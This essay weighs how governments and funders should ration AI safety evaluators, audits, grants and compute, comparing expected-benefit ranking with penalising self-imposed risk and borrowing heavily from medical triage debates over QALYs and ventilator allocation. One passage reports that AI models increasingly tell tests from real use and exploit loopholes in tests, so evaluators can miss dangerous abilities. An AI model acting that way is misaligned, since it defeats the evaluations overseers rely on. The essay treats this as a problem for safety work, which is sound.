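# Prioritising scarce AI safety resources: expected benefit and self-imposed risk

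## The resources, the claimants and the question

AI safety resources are the people, money and computing power that governments, companies and charities use to find or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The people include evaluators, who test what an AI model can do and how it behaves; auditors, who check a company's safety practices from outside; and researchers, who look for ways to make models safer. There are too few of these people to cover every developer (a company or group that trains AI models) and every system (a model with the tools and safeguards it runs with). Someone therefore has to decide which developers and systems to cover first.

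Doctors have faced this kind of problem for much longer. When organs, intensive-care beds or budgets run short, health services often rank patients by how much good a treatment would do, which health economists measure in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent). A more contested idea is that patients who knowingly damaged their own health should rank lower. In AI safety, one could likewise send evaluators and money wherever they prevent the most harm, and one could ask whether a developer that knowingly takes risks loses some of its claim to help. Little published work addresses the second question for AI developers, so most of the arguments come from the debate about patients, and it isn't obvious that they apply to developers.

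### What is scarce, and who hands it out

The resource most like a doctor's time is the evaluator week, meaning one qualified tester working on one system for a week. The UK's main public source of evaluator weeks is the AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release and studies safeguards against misuse. Its US counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could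 threaten national security (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), and assess the systems of foreign rivals. In both countries, officials choose which systems to test, as far as developers give them access.

Private firms also supply evaluator weeks, which the developer allocates. The developer decides whether to bring in an outside evaluator and, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), can limit what that evaluator sees.

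An audit covers more than an evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as outside experts using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and conduct against relevant standards. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also say that rapidly increasing the number of audit providers is one of the field's most urgent challenges. Part of the difficulty is that developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and the auditors have to return.

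Employers mostly decide what safety researchers work on. A developer decides how many of its staff work on safety and on which models, and institutes and universities make the same decisions about their own staff. Each researcher also affects the allocation slightly by choosing an employer.

Grants let outsiders take part in AI safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute puts its grant-making at more than £15 million. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, which would fund 25 projects if each got the maximum. Grants often come with computing power (compute). Elizabeth Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, described an international scheme, the Alignment Project, that offers researchers both. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth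 over £1.5 billion.

Developers hold most of the compute that could go to safety work, and they decide how to split it between safety and everything else. Occasionally they give some away. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, announced a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, as part of a package that included up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

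### How short the supply is

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and just over a hundred technical staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

The US centre gets far less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and some two dozen other organisations gave Congress the figures in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026): $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, including $10 million for the centre. The $10 million is a maximum, since the text in which Congress directed the spending, reproduced by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, reads "up to $10,000,000". The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI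 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Reporters disagree about the size of the gap. The Associated Press put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, which fits the Associated Press ratio better. Both budgets are small compared with the industry the two bodies examine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

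More money may be coming. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the UK institute an additional £120 million but didn't say over how many years, so the annual amount is unknown. In the US, a bill before the House of Representatives would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. But extra funding is slow to increase the number of evaluator weeks. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the same House hearing that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector.

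The list of claimants is long and growing. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models, in 2025. That count excludes every developer without one. A system can also trail the leaders and still matter. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On hacking, at least, both models are well within the one-year limit.

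A week of evaluator time also reveals less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability. Evaluations also have to happen promptly, because within a year most people have stopped using the model being tested. When the UK government decided in 2026 to disband DSIT, then the institute's parent department, Lionel Tarassenko warned the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported.

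### The developer, the system and the public

In a hospital, the same person usually receives the treatment, undergoes the examination and benefits from the result. Infectious disease is an exception, since curing one person also protects others. In AI safety, these three roles are separate. The developer receives the help, evaluators examine the system, and the work protects the public.

The model card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, according to Transformer. OpenAI gained expert labour spent testing its own model. If fixing those vulnerabilities prevented any harm, much of the benefit went to people outside the arrangement, including anyone a criminal might have used the model against.

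Evaluating a model and helping its developer can be quite separate. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and evaluators can study it whether or not its developer, Z.ai, wants their help. NIST lists a completed assessment of it by the US centre. Auditors can also help a developer protect its models from theft without testing any of them. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole company. A model that is never released can still cause harm, and good results on one system don't show that the company behind it makes sound decisions.

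The public has the least say of any party. According to Brundage and colleagues, users and other outsiders receive the benefits and bear the risks of systems that they can barely scrutinise or contest. While a hospital that moves a patient down its list mainly affects that patient, an institute that moves a developer down its list also lowers the priority of everyone the developer's systems might harm, unless somebody protects those people in another way.

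### Benefit and risk

The *expected benefit* of a resource is the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that it prevents that harm. If a week of testing has a 2% chance of stopping a flaw that would otherwise cost the public £500 million, the expected benefit of that testing is £10 million.

That 2% has to cover both finding the flaw and someone acting on the finding. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers did act, adding safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But although the US centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government forced it offline in 2026, Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

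The word "otherwise" in the example refers to the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the resource. If the developer's own staff would have fixed the same flaw before release, the outside evaluator's week of work prevented no harm.

*Marginal benefit* is the expected benefit of one more unit of a resource, given what is already in place. If a second week of testing raises the chance of stopping the £500 million flaw from 2% to 2.5%, that week is worth £2.5 million, a quarter of the first week's value. In a real case, the British and American bodies both examined GLM-5.2, and the value of the later examination depends on what the earlier one left unknown.

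In symbols, let $H_n$ be the harm that occurs when a developer gets $n$ units of help, and let $E$ stand for the probability-weighted average. Then

$$B(n) = E[H_0] - E[H_n]$$

is the expected benefit of all $n$ units, and $B(n+1) - B(n)$ is the marginal benefit of the next one. $H_0$ is the counterfactual. It does not describe a world without any safety work, only the harm that remains after everybody else has done what they would have done anyway.

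A *self-imposed risk* is one that a party knowingly takes, could avoid, and bears itself, as when a developer keeps no backup of a costly training run and stands to lose its own money. An *imposed risk* is one that a party's choice places on others who did not agree to it, as when a developer releases a model without checking whether it helps people make weapons. A single decision can involve both. A developer with lax security risks having a valuable model stolen and exposes other people to whatever the thief does with it.

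### Two questions and four positions

Should expected benefit set the order in which developers and systems get help? Should a developer have a weaker claim to help if it took the risk knowingly? Any combination of answers is possible. Someone could rank by benefit and use past conduct only to break ties, or reject both tests and draw lots.

The two questions are easy to confuse because a developer's recklessness also bears on the expected benefit of helping it. A reckless developer may have more flaws for an evaluator to catch, which raises the benefit, but it may also ignore what the evaluator finds, which lowers it. In both cases, the recklessness is evidence about how much good the help would do. Holding the recklessness against the developer is a separate step, which affects the developer's priority even when the help would do just as much good elsewhere.

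Four positions have emerged from these questions, some of them worked out for patients and only then extended to AI:

1. Resources should go wherever they prevent the most expected harm, and a developer's past choices matter only as evidence about that.
2. A developer that knowingly and avoidably created its own need for help should rank below one that did not, even when helping either would do equal good.
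3. Nobody should lower a claimant's priority for having brought its need on itself, whatever else goes into the ranking.
4. Evaluators and auditors should go first to the developers that put other people at the greatest risk, and those developers should pay for the work.

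## How medicine ranks patients by expected benefit

The proposal to send safety resources wherever they prevent the most expected harm uses a method from health economics. Dialysis keeps people alive and a hip replacement lets them walk without pain, so a health service that can't pay for everyone's treatment needs a common unit of benefit to compare the two. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), but AI safety doesn't have a common unit yet.

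### From an interview to a QALY

A QALY calculation starts with a quality weight for each state of health. Full health has a weight of 1, and a state people consider no better than being dead has a weight of 0. Economists get these weights by asking people to make choices.

In a *time trade-off*, the interviewer describes a state, such as constant pain and trouble walking, and asks the person to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and adjusts its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at eight years, the state's weight is 8/10, or 0.8.

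A *standard gamble* uses risk instead of time. The person can stay in the described state for certain, or take a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise kills them immediately. The interviewer varies $p$ until the person is indifferent, and that $p$ is the weight. Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death, but no more, gives the state a weight of 0.8. The two methods can give different weights, because someone who hates taking risks will demand a high $p$ even if they think the state is no better than others do.

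In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. Rather than interviewing every patient like this, it mostly relies on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. A formula fitted to the public's valuations turns the answers into a weight. When NICE (2026) opened a consultation on a newer formula in April, it explained that the existing one rested on data from the early 1990s. English drug decisions have therefore depended partly on how people at that time imagined living with various illnesses.

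The rest is arithmetic. Let $q_t$ be the patient's quality weight in year $t$ with the treatment, $q'_t$ the weight without it, and $r$ the discount rate. Then

$$\text{QALYs gained} = \sum_{t} \frac{q_t - q'_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Suppose two patients will both die at once without treatment. Ignoring discounting, treatment would give the first patient ten more years at a quality of 0.8, which is 8 QALYs, and the second patient five more years at a quality of 1.0, which is 5 QALYs. Treating the first patient therefore counts as the bigger benefit, even though that patient would be less healthy.

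Discounting gives less weight to later benefits, just as accountants discount later costs. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5% a year, counting the first year in full, the 8 QALYs become about 6.9 and the 5 become about 4.7. The order stays the same here, but discounting can matter a lot for prevention, because a healthy year thirty years from now counts as only about 0.36 of a healthy year today.

### What a QALY may cost

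Economists rank treatments by their extra cost per extra QALY compared with current care. If both treatments in the example cost £200,000, the first costs £25,000 per QALY and the second £40,000 (again without discounting).

Since April 2026 NICE has judged most medicines against a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000, though its committees have some discretion. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine below the old range normally passed, one inside it needed other considerations in its favour, such as being innovative, and one above it did not count as cost-effective. Under the new range, the £25,000 treatment is at the favourable end and the £40,000 one is too expensive. The largest exception is for ultra-rare diseases, where NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000.

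In theory the threshold should equal what the health service gives up. With a fixed budget, the money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care, so the drug is worth buying only if it produces more health than it displaces. But NICE's original range wasn't based on measurements of displaced care, and ministers raised it as part of a trade deal with the United States. In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (2026), Edwards, a health economist, cited York University research suggesting that £3 billion spent on prevention could yield 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same money spent on treatment. That is just under £5,000 per QALY for prevention and roughly £15,000 for treatment. If those figures are right, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY takes about two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

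The patients who gain from the new range are easier to find than those who will go without something else, whom nobody can name. In November 2026, Marshall reported the drug industry's estimate of how many patients it would help in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*.

### Ranking people at the bedside

A cost-per-QALY threshold ranks treatments, usually long before anyone knows which patients will need them. A doctor with one free ventilator and two patients who need it has to rank the patients, and has no time to estimate QALYs. In their guidelines for this situation, American state officials mostly aimed to save as many lives as possible, which meant predicting who would survive.

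Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidelines for 26 states. Most used a version of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a worst possible total of 24. New York gave top priority to patients scoring below 8 and lowest priority to those scoring 12 or more. Eleven states also excluded patients for conditions such as metastatic cancer or severe dementia. Piscitello and colleagues found no discussion of validation in any of the guidelines.

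Several research groups have since applied the rules to old hospital records. A triage score has to put patients in the right order, and the usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. About nine in ten patients had COVID-19. In the ten hospitals reserved for testing the predictions, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, and New York's three tiers had an AUC of 0.51. Adding the patient's age raised SOFA's AUC to 0.62 (0.66 according to the paper's abstract), which is still poor. SOFA's predictions were least accurate for the youngest and oldest patients. Based on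 SOFA alone, the predicted death rate was 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%.

SOFA does better in other settings. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024), SOFA predicted mortality better than age did among 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.63. Among 2,648 patients in hospital with COVID-19, it did worse than age, with 0.68 against 0.80. This makes it harder to write a guideline in advance, because the score's accuracy depends on the disease, which may not exist yet.

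Guidelines based on the same score can also pick out different people. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied New York's rules and a well-known alternative by Douglas White and Bernard Lo to 40,439 intensive-care admissions. New York's rules put 9% of admissions in the lowest-priority group and White and Lo's put 4% there, but only 1.6% were in both groups. All these patients had received a ventilator, and 39% of New York's lowest group and 56% of White and Lo's survived to leave hospital. New York's lowest group had used about a tenth of all ventilator hours. Turning these patients away would have led to more deaths among them, and whether it would have saved more lives than it lost depends on who got the ventilators instead.

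These errors affect some races more than others. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that, among nearly 112,000 intensive-care admissions, Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same SOFA score. In New York's top tier, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of White patients. Creatinine, a blood marker that SOFA uses to assess the kidneys, may be part of the reason. Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points to make the death rates match. By that standard, the strictest of the three systems they tested would have wrongly lowered the priority of 15.6% of Black patients' admissions in a severe shortage.

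Other results are more reassuring. Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates between Black and White COVID-19 patients with scores of 3 or more. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* also found no apparent worsening of racial disparities, though its patients were mostly White or non-Hispanic. But comparing only how many people of each race land in each tier can easily miss the problem. In the data Miller and colleagues used, Black and White patients had almost identical scores overall, and the bias showed up only in who died.

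Supporters of ranking by benefit can accept all of this and ask for a better score. Until there is one, ranking patients by a score with an AUC of 0.51 is close to choosing them at random, even though it is presented as a ranking by benefit.

### Why maximise?

If the estimates are good, the case for maximising is quite simple. A year of health is worth the same whoever gets it, so a health service should produce as many such years as it can. Alan Williams, the health economist who did much to promote the QALY in Britain, defended this view in a reply printed after *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), by the philosopher John Harris. Williams argued that patients should get an improvement in health, whatever their wealth or social standing, unless that would prevent a greater improvement for someone else.

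Any other rule produces less health from the same budget. If a service funds a treatment at £40,000 per QALY while refusing one at £20,000, moving £40,000 from the first to the second loses one QALY and gains two. Anyone who defends the original split has to explain what outweighs the extra QALY.

English judges have reasoned similarly. In 1995 Jaymee Bowen, a child with leukaemia, was refused a second bone marrow transplant because of its cost and low chance of success. As *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* recounts, Sir Thomas Bingham ruled against her father, reasoning that limited budgets should go "to the maximum advantage of the maximum number of patients".

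### Double jeopardy

Harris objected to using QALYs to choose between patients, though not to using them to choose between treatments for the same patient. Someone who would rather have one healthy year than three painful ones hasn't thereby agreed that a stranger with a healthy year ahead should live in their place.

Ranking patients by expected benefit disadvantages disabled people most. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* gives the example of two patients who have the same life-extending surgery, after which one is in perfect health and the other has a disability with a weight of 0.7. If both live ten more years, the surgery yields 10 QALYs for the first and 7 for the second, so the first has priority. Harris called this a kind of double jeopardy, because misfortune has already made someone's life worse and that worse life then counts as a reason not to save them. Some states even have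 weights below zero, and *The QALY is ableist* points out that extending the life of a person in such a state counts as a loss.

In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) accepted that QALYs can have this effect on disabled people but argued that it isn't unjust. They noted that where treatments improve life without extending it, QALYs tend to favour people in poor health, who have more room to improve. For life-saving treatments, they used John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a test of fairness in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. In one of their cases, only one donor heart is available for two patients. Otto would live 20 years with it, and Richard would live 38.

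Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* calculates the expected number of years under each rule for someone with an even chance of being either man. If the heart always goes to Richard, it is $0.5 \times 38 = 19$. If a coin decides, it is $(0.25 \times 20) + (0.25 \times 38) = 14.5$.

One of Harris's replies was that Rawls expected people behind the veil of ignorance to avoid the worst outcome, not to maximise the average. I think a cautious chooser should still reject the coin toss here.

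Under both rules, a person behind the veil has an even chance of dying. The only difference is that giving the heart to Richard ensures that the survivor gets the longer life. Harris also argued that random selection leaves everyone eligible for survival. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues replied in *Another peep behind the veil* that a guaranteed 50% chance of survival is still a 50% chance.

The veil argument's weakness is that real patients know who they are. A woman born with a disability can expect to lose whenever such a rule compares her with an otherwise similar patient without one, and the years she loses go to other people. US lawmakers have partly accepted this objection. According to *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, the Inflation Reduction Act bars Medicare officials from evaluating medicines in ways that place less value on extending a disabled person's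 life.

Removing the discrimination creates other problems. Beckstead and Ord showed this in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* with the example of two sighted 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth. Both will die without treatment, and there are resources to treat only one, in one of three ways. The last column uses the weight of 0.5 that economists commonly give to blindness.

| Option | Who lives | Result | QALYs |
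|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | 45 years, blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth | 60 years, blind | 30 |
| Z | Beth | 35 years, sighted | 35 |

Suppose option X saves Alice, who would be blind, while Y and Z save Beth, who would be blind in Y but able to see in Z. Y seems better than X because Beth would gain 15 more years than Alice in the same condition. Z seems better than Y because Beth prefers it and Alice dies either way. But Alice would live longer in X than Beth would in Z, and Z's only advantage is that Beth would be able to see, so anyone who wants to avoid disability discrimination must choose X over Z. These three choices form a cycle.

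A doctor who accepts the circle can behave oddly. Suppose all three medicines are available and the doctor, following Beth's wishes, is about to give her Z. Then the vial of Y breaks. Nobody was going to use Y, but the choice is now between X and Z, so the doctor must treat Alice instead. Beckstead and Ord conclude that every ranking rule has at least one unattractive result, and that it's far from clear that the QALY's is the worst. That seems right, but Harris could still say that discrimination is the worst.

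### Whether numbers count, and when to draw lots

Harris still wanted doctors to save as many lives as possible. John Taurek rejected even that aim in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, David needs all of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of surviving. He argued that losses don't add up across people, because each of the five stands to lose only their own life.

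The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a common reply. If the drug could save either David or Anna, tossing a coin seems fair. But if it could save Ben along with Anna and the doctor still tosses the coin, Ben's presence has made no difference, and he can complain that his life counted for nothing. Michael Otsuka has objected that this reply implicitly combines Anna's and Ben's claims, which Taurek said nobody could do.

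Even if the reply works, it applies only when people have similar amounts at stake. When QALYs are added up, many small benefits can also outweigh saving a life. Harris cited a BBC estimate from the 1980s that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis, 266 through hip replacements or 1,197 through anti-smoking campaigns. A strict maximiser would fund the campaigns first and dialysis last. Harris thought saving lives should normally come before improving them, and one can agree without accepting Taurek's proposal to toss a coin when choosing between saving one person and saving several.

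John Broome gave lotteries a more limited role in *Fairness* (1990). He argued that some reasons for giving a person a good are *claims*, meaning that the person is owed it, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, which can't be divided, a lottery partly satisfies both claims by giving each patient an equal chance of receiving it. Broome thought that fairness competes with other considerations, so a large enough gain in total benefit can justify skipping the lottery.

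Beckstead and Ord find it hard to believe that a government should draw lots to decide which medical research to fund. The idea is less strange when choosing between patients, and four of the state guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed, including New York's, listed a lottery as a possible tiebreaker. Broome's argument may also justify a lottery across priority tiers. If a survival score barely predicts who will live, patients in different tiers may have nearly equal claims, and a lottery among them would be fairer.

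### The worst off, and combining principles

Maximisers value an extra year of life equally whether it goes to someone who has had a good life or a terrible one. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* sets out the alternative view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. NICE's committees apply a mild version of this view. They can multiply the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the disease is severe enough, so the health service might pay £59,500 for a QALY instead of £35,000, the top of the standard range.

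That extra money comes out of other patients' care, so supporters of the weighting have to accept a smaller total of health. A multiplier of 1.7 limits that loss, because a much larger benefit to a healthier person still takes priority. A rule that always put the sickest first could use up the whole budget on patients whom doctors can barely help. It's also unclear who the worst off are. An 80-year-old in intensive care is worse off today than a 20-year-old with a slower fatal disease, but has already lived sixty years longer.

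Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel took the lifetime view in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). They examined eight simple principles, including lotteries, treating the sickest first, saving the most lives and rewarding past contributions. Some would extend the last of these to penalising patients responsible for their illness. They argued that no single principle was enough. For example, a lottery leaves out how much each patient would gain, and saving the most lives leaves out how long the survivors will live.

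Their own proposal, the *complete lives system*, combines five of the eight principles. It favours younger people who haven't yet had a full life, though it ranks adolescents and young adults above infants. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries to choose between similar patients, and in emergencies gives priority to people whose work will save others, such as those making a vaccine. They replied to the charge of ageism that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that favours the young, unlike one that favours a race, can benefit each person at some point in life.

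Combining principles requires deciding how much each should count, and Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel gave no formula for that. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a condition likely to cause death within a year. In their ventilator guidelines, Pennsylvania's officials counted the short life expectancy and New York's did not, so this patient would have had intermediate priority in Pennsylvania and high priority in New York.

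## Ranking AI developers and systems by expected benefit

Someone who accepts the case for maximising benefit in medicine can apply the same reasoning to AI safety and assign each researcher, week of evaluator time or unit of compute to wherever it prevents the most harm. A reckless developer would then get a month of testing ahead of a careful one if the testing would prevent more harm there.

Allocating safety resources by expected benefit helps the public more than the developers who receive them, though it can look like a reward for recklessness. Published attempts to rank by benefit in AI safety mostly cover research programmes, tests and types of attack, and leave out developers.

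### Five terms

An allocator can estimate the expected benefit of a unit of help by multiplying five terms:

$$B = p \times H \times r \times a \times c$$

- $p$ is the probability that the system causes the harm without the extra work.
- $H$ is the size of the harm.
- $r$ is the share of the risk that the work would remove if the developer acted on all the findings.
- $a$ is the probability that the developer does act on them.
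- $c$ is the probability that nobody else would have done the same work anyway.

Because the terms multiply, a low value for one can cancel out a high value for another. If the other terms are equal, a developer that has a 20% risk and acts on one finding in twenty offers the same expected benefit as one that has a 1% risk and acts on every finding.

Risk analysts often break down $p \times H$ further. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often somebody starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. If criminals attempt an attack 40 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do £2 million of damage with each success, the expected harm is £4 million a year.

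How the developer releases the model matters too. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers and lower for one that only vetted customers can use. It can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, since anyone can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Open weights also affect $r$, because nobody can recall the copies after release, so a review that comes too late may remove very little of the risk.

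There is little evidence on $r$ for any developer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how fast a developer can safely advance, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Evaluators can at least avoid wasting time on systems that turn out to be harmless. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving on to realistic and expensive ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear. A model that clearly fails the simplified version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one.

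The last term, $c$, accounts for the counterfactual. An offer of outside help can change $c$, because the developer may cut its own testing in response.

### Three developers and three months

Suppose an institute has three months of reviewer time and three developers to choose from. The harm would be 1,000 units at any of them. Each developer would act on whatever the reviewers found, and nobody else would do the work, so $a$ and $c$ are both 1. Developer A is careful, B is careless, and C is a small company that releases open-weight models. A month of review removes a larger share of the risk at C than at the others, perhaps because C has done less testing. Each further month at the same developer brings half the benefit of the month before.

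| Developer | Risk | Share removed by one month | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1/10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 5% | 1/10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| C | 2% | 1/5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The institute should send the first month to B, where it prevents 5 units of harm. A second month at B would prevent only 2.5, so the next month goes to C, where it prevents 4. The last month goes back to B, bringing the total harm prevented to 11.5 units.

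Giving each developer one month of review, which ignores the differences between them, prevents 10 units. Giving all three months to B, the riskiest developer, prevents only 8.75. Ranking developers by risk can therefore give a different order from ranking them by expected benefit. C is less than half as risky as B, but once B has had a month of review, the next month does more good at C.

Ranking by benefit can leave careful developers waiting a long time. A gets nothing, although it has done nothing wrong. If the institute found more reviewers, the fourth month would go to C and the fifth to B, and the sixth would be a tie between A's first month and C's third.

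The order also depends on the terms that the example holds fixed. If B acted on only half of the findings, its first month would be worth 2.5 instead of 5. The institute would then help C, then B, then C again, for a total of 8.5. B would lose a month because help does less good there, which doesn't require blaming B.

Coordination matters as well. Suppose two institutes have one month each and use the table without consulting each other. Both go to B and together prevent 7.5 units. If they had talked first, one would have gone to C and they would have prevented 9.

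A and B differ only in their starting risk, and the same month prevents five times as much harm at B. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows a similar effect in a model where a developer moves some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The extra research roughly halves the accumulated danger in both, but it removes 24 percentage points of risk in the more dangerous scenario and 11 in the other. The model is built on forecasters' judgements, so these results illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it.

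Published grades for developers are a poor substitute for this calculation. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company scored above a C- for existential safety, the category that covers catastrophic loss of control, and most scored a D or lower, so the grades barely distinguish the companies. Even a clear failing grade would mostly be evidence about $p$. An allocator would still need to know how much of the risk a month of work could remove.

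### Quality-adjusted research years

People have tried to estimate the benefit of AI safety work for at least a decade. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that earlier work is better, other things being equal, partly because additional work has diminishing returns and more people will probably join later. An early project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute proposed a model of the cost-effectiveness of extra AI safety resources, with experts supplying some of the numbers.

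In 2023 modellers working for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, defined a unit called the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The modellers use weights to convert other kinds of work, counting a professor's hour as ten scientist's hours and an engineer's or PhD student's hour as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

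For each participant in a programme, the modellers multiply these weights and add up the results over a 60-year career, discounting later work and accounting for the chance that the person leaves AI. They do the same for the career the person would have had without the programme. The benefit is the difference between the two totals, which they divide by the cost to get QARYs per million dollars.

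*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives a simple example. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, who each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and then work for 58 years, on adversarial robustness if they join the programme and on something irrelevant to safety if they don't. Before discounting, each student adds $0.02 \times 58 = 1.16$ QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

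The full model has many more inputs. The table combines its results for students with those in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference, and a trojan is a hidden trigger planted in an AI model.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
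| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
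| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

It's hard to believe that a conference party is 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist to work on safety. The estimate comes from multiplying a very small change in what the guests work on by a large number of careers, many of them professors'. The scientist's year also has large multipliers. It comes to 84 QARYs because the modellers assumed ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

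The party's figure is also an average at one small budget, but an allocator needs the marginal benefit. The modellers noted that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, so a funder who spent a million dollars on parties shouldn't expect 29,000 QARYs.

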